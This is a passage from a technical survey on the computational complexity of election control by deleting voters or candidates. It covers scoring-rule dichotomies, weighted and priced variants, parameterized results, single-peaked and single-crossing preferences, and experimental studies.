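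Approval voting lets a ballot approve any number of rivals, so the covering task becomes as general as Set Cover. Bui and colleagues turn each set into a ballot that approves its elements, then add ballots approving p until all candidates have the same score. For p to win alone, every element must lose at least one point, so the deleted ballots form a set cover. They also show that an efficient algorithm can get within a factor of order log m of the fewest deletions, and that this is essentially optimal unless P = NP. Deleting voters is therefore hard under approval voting, while deleting candidates is easy, which is the reverse of plurality.

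### The classification of pure scoring rules

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2018), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, settled the question for every pure scoring rule whose vectors a computer can generate efficiently. Constructive control by deleting voters is solvable in polynomial time under these rules:

- plurality, (1, 0, …, 0);
- 2-approval, (1, 1, 0, …, 0);
- 3-veto, (1, …, 1, 0, 0, 0);
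- generalized 2-veto, (0, …, 0, −β, −α) for any fixed α ≥ β ≥ 0;
- the rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0).

The voter-deletion problem is NP-complete under all others. Generalized 2-veto includes veto (β = 0), ordinary 2-veto (α = β) and the trivial rule under which all candidates always tie (α = β = 0).

Several vectors can describe the same rule, because adding a constant to all entries or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes who wins. The classification treats such vectors as equivalent, and it also ignores differences that occur for only finitely many values of the number of candidates. Borda is not equivalent to any rule on the list, so deleting voters is NP-complete under Borda. The problem is also NP-complete under (2, 1, 0, …, 0), which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, even though it is easy under both plurality and 2-approval.

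Under generalized 2-veto with α > β, two kinds of ballot are useful for the chair to delete. Deleting a ballot that ranks p last raises p by α and the candidate just above p by β. Deleting a ballot that ranks p second last raises p by only β and the last candidate by α. The chair normally prefers to delete ballots that rank p last, but too many of these deletions may raise the same rival.

The algorithm uses a number ℓ for which ℓ(α − β) ≥ β. Deleting ℓ ballots that rank p last, each with a different candidate just above p, raises p by ℓα and no rival by more than β, so p gains at least ℓβ on every rival. Deleting ℓ ballots that rank p second last can't do better. The chair therefore only needs to search for solutions where either fewer than ℓ of the deleted ballots rank p second last, or the remaining ballots that rank p last have fewer than ℓ different candidates just above p. Since ℓ depends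 only on the rule, the chair can try all the possibilities in polynomial time.

With penalties of 1 and 2, ℓ is 1, so the chair deletes every ballot that ranks p last before deleting any that rank p second last. With penalties of 9 and 10, ℓ is 9, and the algorithm may have to try all sets of up to eight candidates or ballots. This still takes polynomial time but is slow for a large election.

The rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0) is equivalent to (1, 0, …, 0, −1), so deleting a ballot that ranks a first and b last takes a point from a and gives one to b. The chair starts with the ballots that rank p last, since deleting each one gives p a point. If there are more of them than the budget allows, the chair repeatedly deletes one whose favourite currently has the highest score. Otherwise the chair deletes them all, which fixes p's final score, and must then move surplus points from the leading rivals to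 candidates who have room for them. Deleting a remaining ballot moves one point from its first candidate to its last. Finding the fewest deletions that achieve this is a minimum-cost flow problem, which has well-known polynomial-time algorithms.

This method no longer works after a small change in the points. The rule (3, 1, …, 1, 0) is equivalent to (2, 0, …, 0, −1), under which deleting a voter takes two points from that voter's favourite and returns one to their last-ranked candidate. The points therefore no longer pass through the network unchanged, and the problem is NP-complete.

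### Adding a reversed ballot

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor obtained their easy cases from an earlier classification for the problem of adding voters, *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2014). In the adding-voters problem, the chair may add at most k voters from a pool of unregistered voters.

A dual rule, formed by reversing the scoring vector and changing the sign of every entry, links the two problems. The dual of t-approval is t-veto, and (2, 1, …, 1, 0) is its own dual. Deleting a ballot under one rule changes the gaps between candidates in the same way as adding the reversed ballot under the dual rule. In the seven-voter election under 2-approval, deleting voter 3, whose ballot is a b c p, takes a point from both a and b. Adding a voter with the ballot p c b a under 2-veto has the same effect, because that voter vetoes both a and b.

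To use this link, the chair must also build an election under the dual rule that starts with the same score gaps between candidates. Standard constructions add candidates who absorb the unwanted points. Every algorithm for adding voters then becomes an algorithm for deleting voters under the dual rule.

| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, 2-approval | easy | easy |
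| 3-approval | easy | NP-complete |
| Veto, 2-veto | easy | easy |
| 3-veto | NP-complete | easy |
| (α, β, 0, …, 0) with α > β > 0 | easy | NP-complete |
| (0, …, 0, −β, −α) with α > β > 0 | NP-complete | easy |
| (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | easy | easy |

Under 3-approval, the contrast between adding and deleting voters again depends on whether the useful ballots approve p. A chair who adds voters wants ballots that approve p. Each of these gives points to only two rivals, so the task is to pack edges in a graph. A chair who deletes voters wants to remove ballots that don't approve p, and each of these approves three rivals.

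### Why hardness takes more work

Hardness doesn't carry over as directly as the algorithms do. A reduction usually needs some ballots just to set the starting scores. Registered voters can provide these ballots when the chair adds voters, because the chair can't remove them. But when the chair deletes voters, any ballot can be deleted, so the proof must ensure that the chair gains nothing by deleting the ones that set the scores.

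Under any scoring rule, the chair has no reason to delete a ballot that ranks p first. But some ballots may have to rank a rival ahead of p, and Hemaspaandra and Schnoor protect these from deletion by making each deletion force more deletions. Take the rule (1, 0, …, 0, −2), and suppose a dummy candidate d₁ is tied with p and a ballot ranks a rival first and d₁ last. If the chair deletes this ballot, d₁ gains 2 points and overtakes p. To bring d₁ back down, the chair must delete two ballots that rank d₁ first. These rank another dummy, d₂, last, so d₂ gains 4 points and the chair needs four more deletions, and so on.

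After nine such steps, the chair has deleted 1,023 ballots, so a short chain is enough to exceed a limit of 1,000 deletions. When a first place adds more points than a last place subtracts, the number of deletions doesn't grow this way, and the proof uses a longer chain instead.

Other rules resemble 3-approval or 4-veto closely enough for a direct proof. If the third place on the ballot is worth more than the fourth-last for some number of candidates, it is also worth more for every larger number, because the rule is pure. Depending on where the points drop between those two places, either the top three places are better than a large share of the places below them, or the bottom four are worse than a large share of those above. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor encode triples in the top places in the first case and in the bottom places in the second. They treat the remaining rules, which have at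 most two special places at the top and three at the bottom, case by case.

The result also shows that exactly the same rules are easy when the chair may delete only certain voters. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor show that bribery is easy under the same scoring rules as deleting voters, but under (0, …, 0, −1, −2) it becomes NP-complete when some voters can't be bribed.

### Weighted votes

*Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) studies elections in which voters have different weights, as in a shareholders' meeting. It still limits the number of voters the chair may delete, not their total weight.

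Plurality and veto stay easy when voters have weights, as Lin had shown. Under plurality the chair deletes the heaviest supporters of each leading rival, and under veto the chair deletes the heaviest voters who veto p. Weights make 2-approval and 3-veto NP-complete, while 2-veto stays easy.

For 2-approval, two different weights are enough. The proof starts from an exact-cover problem with N triples and 3q elements, and turns each triple into two candidates, s and s′, and four ballots:

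| Weight | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 2 | s and s′ |
| 1 | s and the triple's first element |
| 1 | s and the triple's second element |
| 1 | s′ and the triple's third element |

Other ballots bring p to 2 points and each element to 3. Since s has 4 points and s′ has 3, the chair must take two points from s and one from s′. Deleting the heavy ballot does this in one deletion but leaves the elements' scores unchanged. Deleting the three light ballots does the same and also takes a point from each of the triple's elements. With at most N + 2q deletions, the chair can delete the three light ballots for only q triples, and these must contain every element exactly once. If all ballots had the same weight, a single deletion couldn't take two points from s, and the construction would fail.

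Under 2-veto, a ballot worth deleting vetoes p and one rival c, so there is one kind of such ballot for each rival. Faliszewski and colleagues give an algorithm for adding weighted voters under 2-approval, which duality carries over to deletion. Deleting a ballot that vetoes both p and c does not narrow the gap between them, so enough of the k deletions must go to other ballots. For each rival c, the chair therefore works out how many deletions can go to ballots that veto both p and c. If the limit is five, for example, the chair keeps only the five heaviest of these ballots as options. Removing options for one rival may tighten the limit for another, so the chair repeats this until nothing changes. If some rival's gap is too wide for any k of the remaining ballots to close, no solution exists. Otherwise the chair deletes the k heaviest remaining ballots, or all of them if there are fewer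 than k, and checks whether p wins.

Where exact solutions are hard to find, a greedy algorithm gives good approximations. It goes through the ballots that don't approve p, from heaviest to lightest, and deletes each one that approves a rival who is still ahead of p. Under t-approval, it never deletes more than t times as many ballots as necessary. It closes each rival's lead with the heaviest ballots available, so even the best solution must delete at least as many ballots to close that lead, and each deletion reduces the leads of at most t rivals. The same bound holds under t-veto, although the proof is harder.

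Faliszewski and colleagues also treat the problem as a weighted form of Set Cover and obtain approximation ratios of order log t for t-approval and log m for t-veto. By contrast, no efficient algorithm guarantees a constant approximation ratio for deleting candidates under plurality unless P = NP.

### Prices and replacements

A voter's price is what the chair must pay to keep her away, and it is separate from her weight. Lin left open how weights or prices would affect the edge-cover problem behind 2-approval. Weights make it NP-complete, but with prices it can be solved in polynomial time, because the chair needs the cheapest edge cover instead of the smallest, and matching methods can find it.

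A 2016 paper by Bredereck and Talmon claimed that finding a minimum-weight edge cover is NP-hard. *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2023) gave a counterexample to the proof, and Bredereck and Talmon confirmed the error. The correction also changed the known complexity of bribery with prices, which is easy under 2-veto and NP-complete under 3-veto.

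The same paper settled a variant in which the chair replaces voters. In a parliament with a fixed number of seats, for instance, the chair can't just remove members but might exchange up to k of them for outsiders. Erdélyi and colleagues had classified many control problems in 2021 and left only this one open, for 2-approval. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra first found a fast algorithm that relies on random choices, and then one that doesn't. The second algorithm also appears in the technical report *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes* (2022).

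Replacement is harder to express as a matching because the final number of voters must be exactly n. Every current voter and every outsider is an edge between the two candidates she approves. An extra point in the network takes up all the unused capacity, so a perfect matching, which uses every point to its full capacity, always contains exactly n voters. Edges for current voters have weight 1 and edges for outsiders have weight 0, so the heaviest perfect matching keeps as many current voters as possible. The chair succeeds if that matching keeps at least n − k of them. The method still works if every voter has a price.

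Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra say at one point that adding weighted voters is NP-complete under 2-approval. The work they cite shows that adding is easy and deleting is NP-complete, as they correctly state elsewhere.

### Stopping a candidate

Destructive control by deleting voters is easy under every scoring rule whose points can be computed efficiently, including Borda and all the t-approval and t-veto rules. As with deleting candidates under Borda, the effects of the deletions on d's lead over a rival w add up. So for each w, the chair tries deleting the k ballots that contribute most to that lead, but keeps any that favour w. Weights don't make this harder, since they only multiply each ballot's contribution.

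Under Borda, the seven voters give a 14 points, b 11, p 10 and c 7. To stop a from winning, the chair can compare a with p, who is 4 points behind. Voters 3 and 5 each rank a first and p last, so each contributes 3 points to a's lead over p. Deleting both leaves p with 10 points and a with 8. No single deletion is enough, because a leads b by 3 points, p by 4 and c by 7, and one ballot contributes at most 2, 3 and 3 points to those leads, respectively.

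Making a candidate p win under Borda by deleting voters is NP-complete because the same deletions must let p catch up with every leading rival. Deleting a ballot may help p against one rival but make no difference against another, or even hurt p.

### Few voters, few candidates or few deletions

With few voters, the chair can try all 2ⁿ subsets of the n voters, even under Borda. Plurality and veto therefore do not differ in difficulty when there are few voters, although they do when the chair deletes candidates instead.

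Elections with few candidates and many voters need a different method. Voters with the same ballot are interchangeable, so the chair only has to decide how many voters of each type to delete. With four candidates, there are 24 possible ballots. Lin points out that trying every combination takes polynomial time for a fixed number of candidates, but is impractical even for moderate numbers. If 1,008 voters were spread evenly over the 24 ballots, there would be 43²⁴ combinations, or about 10³⁹.

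An integer program avoids listing them. It has one variable for each type of ballot, equal to the number of voters of that type the chair deletes. For the seven-voter election under 2-approval, let x be the number of deleted voters who approve a and b, and y the number who approve a and c. Each is at most 2. Since a must lose 2 points and b must lose 1, the chair minimizes x + y subject to x + y ≥ 2 and x ≥ 1.

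The number of variables depends only on the number of candidates, so the problem is FPT in that number by Lenstra's theorem. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (2017) describes this as the typical result for elections in which votes have equal weight and no prices. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) uses Lenstra's algorithm to get the same result for voter control under two rules that use head-to-head comparisons instead of scores.

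The size of the program depends heavily on the rule. With ten candidates, 3-approval needs at most 84 variables, one for each set of three rivals that a voter might approve. Borda has about 3.6 million possible ballots, although the program needs variables only for the ones voters cast.

Deleting weighted voters can be hard even with three candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed scoring vector with at least three different values, while t-approval stays easy when the number of candidates is fixed. Their proof for Borda uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum. Suppose the numbers add up to 2K. One voter with weight K ranks the candidates b > p > a, and each number is the weight of another voter, who ranks them a > p > b. Candidate a then scores 4K, p scores 3K and b scores 2K.

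If the chair deletes voters of total weight L from those who rank a first, a's score falls to 4K − 2L and p's falls to 3K − L. Then p scores at least as much as a only if L is at least K, and at least as much as b only if L is at most K. The chair must therefore delete exactly half of these voters' total weight, which means solving the division problem. Deleting the voter who ranks b first doesn't help, because a would then beat p unless the chair deleted everybody, and the budget is one deletion short of that.

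Deleting voters under t-approval is FPT in the number of deletions for each fixed t. Each deletion takes a point from at most t rivals, so if k deletions are enough, at most tk rivals can be ahead of p. The useful ballots then differ only in which of these leading rivals they approve. For example, under 3-approval with three deletions, there are at most nine leading rivals and 129 relevant types of ballot, and the chair can choose three ballots from these types in at most about 366,000 ways, however many voters there are.

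Under Borda, by contrast, deleting voters is W[2]-hard in the number of deletions, as Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024) proved in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*. It is therefore also W[1]-hard, so an FPT algorithm for this parameter is very unlikely. The problem is FPT if each voter ranks only a few candidates and the parameter includes both that number and the number of deletions.

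Zhou and colleagues also state that deleting voters is easy when each voter ranks at most two candidates. This conflicts with the classification by Hemaspaandra and Schnoor. When a ballot ranks two candidates, one of the counting methods that Zhou and colleagues consider gives 2 points to the first, 1 point to the second and none to anyone else. This is the rule (2, 1, 0, …, 0), for which adding voters is easy but deleting them is NP-complete.

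## How hard deletion is on structured preferences and in experiments

The hardness proofs rely on intricate sets of ballots that real voters may never cast. If voters' preferences follow a simple left-to-right pattern, most of the NP-complete deletion problems become easy. In experiments on plurality, a standard solver found the best candidate deletion in each of 627 real elections, although few of these had both many candidates and many voters. There have been very few experiments on veto.

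### Plurality when the candidates stand on a line

An election is single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less and less as she moves away from her favourite in either direction. Political scientists use this model for societies that focus on one issue, such as taxes. In a single-peaked election, each voter's last choice is at one end of the line, so at most two candidates can be ranked last across all ballots. The seven-voter election isn't single-peaked, because each of its four candidates is last on some ballot.

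The following 22 ballots are single-peaked on the line a b c p d e f.

| Number of voters | Ballot, best candidate first |
|---|---|
| 5 | a b c p d e f |
| 2 | b a c p d e f |
| 1 | c b a p d e f |
| 2 | c p b d a e f |
| 2 | p c d b e a f |
| 2 | d p e c f b a |
| 1 | d e f p c b a |
| 2 | e f d p c b a |
| 5 | f e d p c b a |

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, show that candidate deletion under plurality takes polynomial time on such elections, whether the goal is constructive or destructive. Their algorithms work because a deleted candidate's votes can pass only to the nearest remaining candidate on either side. For example, when the chair deletes c, two of c's three votes go to p and one goes to b.

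The line also removes the difficulty behind the general hardness proof, which was to find ballots whose blockers overlap. On a line, a voter's blockers, the candidates the voter prefers to p, form an unbroken stretch next to p on one side. If two ballots have their blockers on the same side, one set contains the other, as with the first ballot, whose blockers are a, b and c, and the fourth, whose only blocker is c. Finding the smallest union is therefore trivial.

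To make p win, the chair proceeds as follows:

1. Guess which candidate will be p's nearest survivor on the left and which on the right, or that nobody will survive on that side. Delete everyone between them except p.
2. Count the points. If a rival has more points than p, delete that rival and count again until no rival is ahead.
3. Accept if the number of deletions is within the budget. Otherwise, try the next guess.

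Suppose the chair may delete two candidates in the 22-voter election. Three of the 16 guesses begin like this:

| Deleted in step 1 | p | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 5 | 3 | – | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| c, d | 6 | 5 | 3 | – | – | 3 | 5 |

Deleting c and d makes p win alone, and no other pair works. Deleting either leader, a or f, wouldn't help, because a's five votes would go to b and f's to e.

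As with the earlier algorithm for few voters, the right guess fixes p's final score, so the algorithm finds a solution whenever one exists. The number of guesses depends only on the number of candidates. With 300 candidates, the algorithm makes at most 22,650 guesses, even with millions of voters.

For the destructive goal, the chair picks a rival, deletes a stretch of candidates around that rival without deleting d, and checks whether the rival has caught up with d. Deletions elsewhere can't help, since they never add to the rival's score or reduce d's.

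*Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) uses a similar idea for a chair who deletes opposition parties to help a coalition. Under the paper's restricted preferences, deletions in one stretch of opposition parties don't affect the gains from deletions in another, so the chair can work out the best deletions for each stretch separately and combine them.

### The other rules on a line

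Yang and Guo (2013), in *The Control Complexity of r-Approval*, list candidate deletion under t-approval as easy for single-peaked elections. They credit the result to Faliszewski and colleagues, whose theorem covers only plurality, but the algorithm extends to any fixed t. The chair guesses the t nearest survivors on each side of p instead of one. A voter then approves p exactly when she prefers p to the farthest guessed survivor on each side, so the guess again fixes p's score. The guess fails if any of these survivors scores more points than p. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but isn't fast, since 3-approval with 300 candidates requires about 300 billion guesses.

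Veto is simpler because, if at least three candidates survive, those between the two ends have no vetoes. A candidate who starts with vetoes can therefore win only if at most one rival survives. In the 22-voter election, a has 10 vetoes and f has 12. A chair who favours a must delete b, c, p, d and e, and a then beats f by 12 votes to 10. If the chair kept any other single rival instead of f, a would lose.

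The chair can find the best deletion under veto by comparing p with each rival in turn. Carrying it out is another matter, because with 300 candidates it takes at least 298 deletions. Under t-veto, the same argument leaves at most 2t survivors, so for fixed t the chair can check every possible set in polynomial time. (If p has to win alone, the limit for veto is three survivors, as Faliszewski and colleagues note.)

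When preferences are single-peaked, deleting voters also becomes easy under the rules where it is NP-complete in general, such as 3-approval and 4-veto. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this for approval voting when the candidates can be ordered on a line so that each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. This covers t-approval and t-veto because a single-peaked voter's top candidates always form such a stretch.

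The ballots worth deleting don't approve p, so each of them approves candidates on only one side of p, and the chair can treat the two sides separately. On the right, the chair starts with the nearest rival who is ahead of p and deletes just enough ballots that approve this rival. The chair chooses the ballots that reach farthest to the right, because deleting them also takes the most approvals from rivals farther out. The chair then moves on to the next rival who is still ahead.

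### How fragile the pattern is

Faliszewski and colleagues call the single-peaked case "a widely studied but extreme model", since a few mavericks may care about a different issue. If just one more voter in the example ranked p last, three different candidates would be last on some ballot, and no order of the candidates along a line would make every ballot single-peaked.

Yang and Guo study a looser pattern, in which each voter's preferences may have several peaks along the line. Their example is a group choosing a date for an event, where each person has a few favourite days and prefers days close to them. With just two peaks, deleting candidates is again NP-complete under t-approval for every t, including plurality, and deleting voters is NP-complete for every t of at least 3. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a nearly single-peaked election is usually hard to control.

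A different pattern is based on an ordering of the voters instead of the candidates. An election is single-crossing if we can order the voters so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. The table already lists the 22 voters in such an order.

Under plurality, each candidate's supporters are then always next to each other, whichever candidates the chair deletes, because if the voters at both ends of a group prefer p to every other remaining candidate, so does everyone between them. The earlier algorithm for few voters therefore only has to try groups of consecutive voters. For 22 voters, there are 253 such groups, compared with about 4.2 million possible sets of voters, and the number of such groups grows only with the square of the number of voters. This makes candidate deletion under plurality easy here too.

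The same pattern makes candidate deletion easy under veto, because voters who veto the same survivor are also next to each other in the row. Suppose p must end with w vetoes, where w is at least 1. The chair must divide the row into groups of at least w voters, each vetoing a different survivor, with exactly w voters vetoing p. At the boundary between two groups, the voters must switch which of the two survivors they rank lower. Any two candidates switch order only once along the row, so checking neighbouring groups is enough. The chair can build the groups from left to right, recording the largest possible number of survivors at each point, and repeat this for every w.

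### Experiments on random elections

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, carried out the first experimental study of NP-hard control problems. They generated elections with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates and the same choices for the number of voters. For each of the 36 combinations, they tested 500 elections from each of two models:

- In the first model, every possible ballot is equally likely, and voters choose independently.
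- In the second, two random ballots represent the mainstreams of society. Each voter has a one-in-three chance of following the first, a one-in-three chance of following the second, and otherwise casts a different ballot.

Their program tried sets of candidates to delete, starting with the most promising, and stopped after ten minutes. For the constructive goal, it began with candidates whom many voters prefer to p. The plurality shares below are calculated by adding up the paper's detailed counts, and each row covers 18,000 elections.

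| Goal | Ballots | Controllable | Not controllable | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make p win | all equally likely | 32.8% | 28.7% | 38.5% |
| Make p win | two mainstreams | 32.0% | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| Stop d | all equally likely | 75.1% | 15.2% | 9.7% |
| Stop d | two mainstreams | 22.6% | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The paper gives the budget as a third of the number of voters, but for candidate deletion the results make sense only if it was a third of the number of candidates. With 8 candidates and 128 voters, a budget of 42 would let the chair delete all of p's rivals. Yet in 291 of these 500 elections in the first model, the program found that p couldn't win.

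"Not controllable" means that no deletion within the budget works. The program settled those elections, so they were computationally easy in that sense. A timeout leaves open both whether control is possible and whether a better algorithm would have found the answer.

The program timed out only in elections with at least 32 candidates. The number of sets to try grows from 4,943 with 16 candidates and a budget of 5 to about 76 million with 32 candidates and a budget of 10. For the constructive goal, the program found a successful deletion in about a quarter of the 18,000 larger elections, proved only two uncontrollable, and ran out of time on the rest.

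About half of the constructive timeouts were in elections with 16 or fewer voters. The plurality algorithm for few voters could have solved these, since with 16 voters and 128 candidates it takes about 134 million steps, a fraction of a second on a modern computer. These timeouts were therefore due to the search method rather than the difficulty of the elections.

Rothe and Schend conclude that destructive control tends to be much easier than constructive control. For candidate deletion under plurality, that holds in the first model but not in the second. In the second model, the program prevented d from winning less often than it made p win, and it timed out about equally often on both problems.

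### A solver on real ballots

Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, took a different approach and gave the chair's problem to CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program. Their integer program for plurality has one yes-or-no variable for each candidate, which records whether the candidate survives. Another variable for each candidate and ballot records whether that ballot's vote goes to that candidate. The constraints express three conditions:

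- a ballot's vote goes to its highest-ranked survivor;
- deleted candidates get no votes;
- p gets more votes than every other candidate.

CPLEX then looks for the solution with the most survivors, which is the one with the fewest deletions.

They tested it on 627 elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data that includes political elections, sports results and web searches. In each election, p was the first candidate listed. CPLEX found the best deletion in every election, taking less than a second for 613 of them. The whole collection took 407 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. No election with 200 or more candidates took longer than 2.2 seconds.

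These results show that candidate deletion under plurality is often easy in practice, but few elections in the collection could have been hard. The collection has 523 elections with fewer than ten candidates, for which trying every set of survivors, at most 256, would have worked. Most of the larger elections had four or five voters, for which the algorithm for few voters needs only 16 or 32 guesses. The slowest election, which took 324 seconds, had 10 candidates and 5,000 voters. It had only 512 possible sets of survivors, so exhaustive search would probably have been faster.

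Other rules can be much harder for the same solver. Bucklin voting counts each voter's top choice, then adds second choices, and so on until some candidate has the support of a majority. Although candidate deletion is NP-complete under this rule as well, the solver took about 28 hours on the same 627 elections, including around eight and a half hours on one of them.

### Recent studies, and the gap for veto

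Recent work on real data uses deletion mainly to explain results. In *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026) propose using it to measure how close a losing project came to receiving public money. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* describes one such measure, the number of other projects one would have to remove for the project to win. Researchers have calculated such measures for real city budgets. But these elections mostly use approval ballots, and deleting a project frees money instead of passing its votes to others.

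*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) studies single deletions. It defines a spoiler as a losing candidate whose removal changes the set of winners. Finding one takes at most one recount per losing candidate, so the single-deletion case offers little evidence about how hard it is to choose many deletions at once.

No experiment on candidate deletion under veto appears to have been published by December 2026. Rothe and Schend mention earlier experiments on veto, but those concern voters who misreport their preferences. Polyakovskiy and colleagues didn't include veto.

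The same PrefLib elections would also be an easy test for veto. With 4 voters and 100 candidates, at least 96 candidates have no vetoes, so p usually ties for the win from the start. If p has to win alone, every other survivor needs a veto, so at most four rivals can remain, which leaves about 3.9 million sets of surviving rivals to check. A useful test would need many candidates and enough voters for dozens of candidates to survive.

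## What the classifications say about choosing a rule

A group worried about deletions might want the voting rule that makes them hardest to compute. Within the t-approval and t-veto family, the results suggest rules such as 3-approval and 4-veto. Among voting rules in general, none is best against every kind of deletion. NP-hardness is also weak evidence that an election is safe.

### The family in one table

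In the following table, "hard" means NP-complete and "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, both with any number of voters. In the last three columns, the parameter is the number of voters, and "XP only" means that the problem is in XP but W[1]-hard.

| Rule | Candidates: make p win | Candidates: stop d | Voters: make p win | Voters: stop d | Candidates, few voters: make p win | Candidates, few voters: stop d | Voters, few voters: either goal |
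|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | hard | hard | easy | easy | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Veto | hard | hard | easy | easy | XP only | FPT | FPT |
| 2-approval | hard | hard | easy | easy | XP only | FPT | FPT |
| 3-approval | hard | hard | hard | easy | XP only | FPT | FPT |
| 2-veto | hard | hard | easy | easy | XP only | FPT | FPT |
| 3-veto | hard | hard | easy | easy | XP only | FPT | FPT |
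| 4-veto | hard | hard | hard | easy | XP only | FPT | FPT |

Under plurality, deleting candidates is hard only when there are many voters, and deleting voters is always easy. Veto differs from plurality only in that making p win by deleting candidates is hard even when there are few voters. The same results hold for 2-approval, 2-veto and 3-veto as for veto. Under 3-approval and 4-veto, making p win by deleting voters is hard as well.

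Deleting voters becomes hard only at 4-veto, so the entry for 3-veto follows the work of Lin and of Hemaspaandra and Schnoor rather than the 2021 table by Erdélyi and colleagues. That table lists the problem as NP-complete from 3-veto onward, which is the correct threshold for adding and replacing voters.

All seven rules have the same entry in five of the seven columns. In one of the other two, 3-approval and 4-veto rank above the rest, and in the other, plurality ranks below the rest. So no rule ranks above 3-approval or 4-veto in any column.

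Small changes to the question can reverse which rule makes control harder. For a chair who wants p to win, adding voters is easy under 3-approval and hard under 3-veto, the reverse of the result for deleting voters. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that replacing voters is also hard under 3-veto but easy under 2-approval. When voters are weighted, deleting them is hard under 2-approval but easy under 2-veto.

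### Resistant, vulnerable and immune

Papers on control usually label their results "immune" (control can never succeed), "vulnerable" (easy to compute) or "resistant" (NP-hard). Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the stricter label "certifiably vulnerable" for cases where the chair can quickly decide whether control can succeed and also find the best action, such as the smallest set of deletions.

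Immunity needs its own label because immune problems are usually easy to compute. If no deletion can ever stop d from winning, the chair only has to check whether d already wins. A table with only "easy" and "hard" would therefore list immunity, the strongest protection, as "easy", the same label it gives the weakest protection.

The next table gives the labels for deletion under a wider range of rules, with any number of voters. Under fallback voting, each voter ranks only the candidates they approve of. The count then works as in Bucklin voting, but if no candidate reaches a majority, the one with the most approvals wins.

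| Rule | Candidates: make p win | Candidates: stop d | Voters: make p win | Voters: stop d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| 3-approval | resistant | resistant | resistant | vulnerable |
| Fallback | resistant | resistant | resistant | vulnerable |
| Approval | vulnerable | immune | resistant | vulnerable |
| Condorcet | vulnerable | immune | resistant | vulnerable |
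| Borda | resistant | vulnerable | resistant | vulnerable |
| Maximin | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |
| Copeland | resistant | vulnerable | resistant | resistant |

Here the order of the rules does reverse between columns. Plurality does better than approval and Condorcet voting against a chair who deletes candidates to make p win, but worse against one who deletes voters to do so. Only maximin and Copeland, of the rules in the table, are resistant to stopping d by deleting voters, but both are vulnerable to stopping d by deleting candidates. No rule is resistant or immune in all four columns.

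Hemaspaandra and colleagues studied plurality, approval and Condorcet voting and concluded that none of the three protects best against destructive control. They wrote that the right choice depends on which types of control one most wants to prevent. That conclusion depends on types other than deletion. If the chair deletes candidates to stop d, approval and Condorcet voting are immune while plurality is only resistant, and all three are vulnerable if the chair deletes voters. Plurality does better than the other two when the chair adds candidates, where it is resistant and they are vulnerable, and in one version of splitting the voters into two first rounds.

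The 2021 table by Erdélyi and colleagues also includes range voting and normalized range voting, which differ only in whether points change after a deletion. Under range voting, each voter gives every candidate points up to a fixed maximum. Approval voting is range voting with a maximum of 1, and the two have the same four labels. Normalized range voting stretches each ballot so that the voter's favourite gets the maximum and her least favourite gets 0. Suppose the maximum is 2 and a ballot gives a 2 points, b 1 and c 0. If the chair deletes a, b's score on that ballot rises from 1 to 2. With this change, deleting candidates becomes NP-complete for both goals.

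A rule's classification can also change if the chair must replace each deleted candidate with a new one. Making p win under maximin then becomes NP-complete, and range voting is no longer immune to attempts to stop d from winning. For example, suppose the only voter gives 1 point to d, 0 to x and 2 to y. If only d and x stand, d wins and would still win if x were deleted, but d loses if y replaces x.

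### Other rules with few voters

With few voters, deleting voters is FPT under any rule whose winners are easy to compute. Stopping d by deleting candidates is FPT or polynomial under every rule that Chen and colleagues examined. The remaining problem, making p win by deleting candidates, varies far more:

| Rule | Making p win by deleting candidates |
|---|---|
| Maximin | polynomial with any number of voters |
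| Plurality | FPT |
| Veto, and t-approval and t-veto with t ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Borda | NP-hard with 10 voters |
| Copeland | NP-hard with 26 voters |

Plurality, veto, Borda and Copeland are all classified as "resistant" for this problem when there are many voters, but plurality could be much easier to control than the others in a small committee. The numbers 10 and 26 don't show that Borda is harder to control than Copeland, because they are only the sizes of the elections used in the proofs, and neither proof covers a committee of seven.

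Maximin is the easiest rule in this table, but that depends on the chair being free to delete any candidate except p. In *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*, Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025) studied elections in which each party must nominate exactly one of its potential candidates, and asked whether some choice of nominees makes a given party's candidate the sole winner. Under maximin, this problem is solvable in polynomial time with up to three voters and NP-complete with four or more, even if no party has more than two potential candidates. Under Copeland, it is NP-complete with three or more voters.

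Deleting an opponent never lowers p's maximin score. But when a party must nominate one of two potential candidates, keeping one out brings in the other, who may hurt p in a different way.

### Counting resistances

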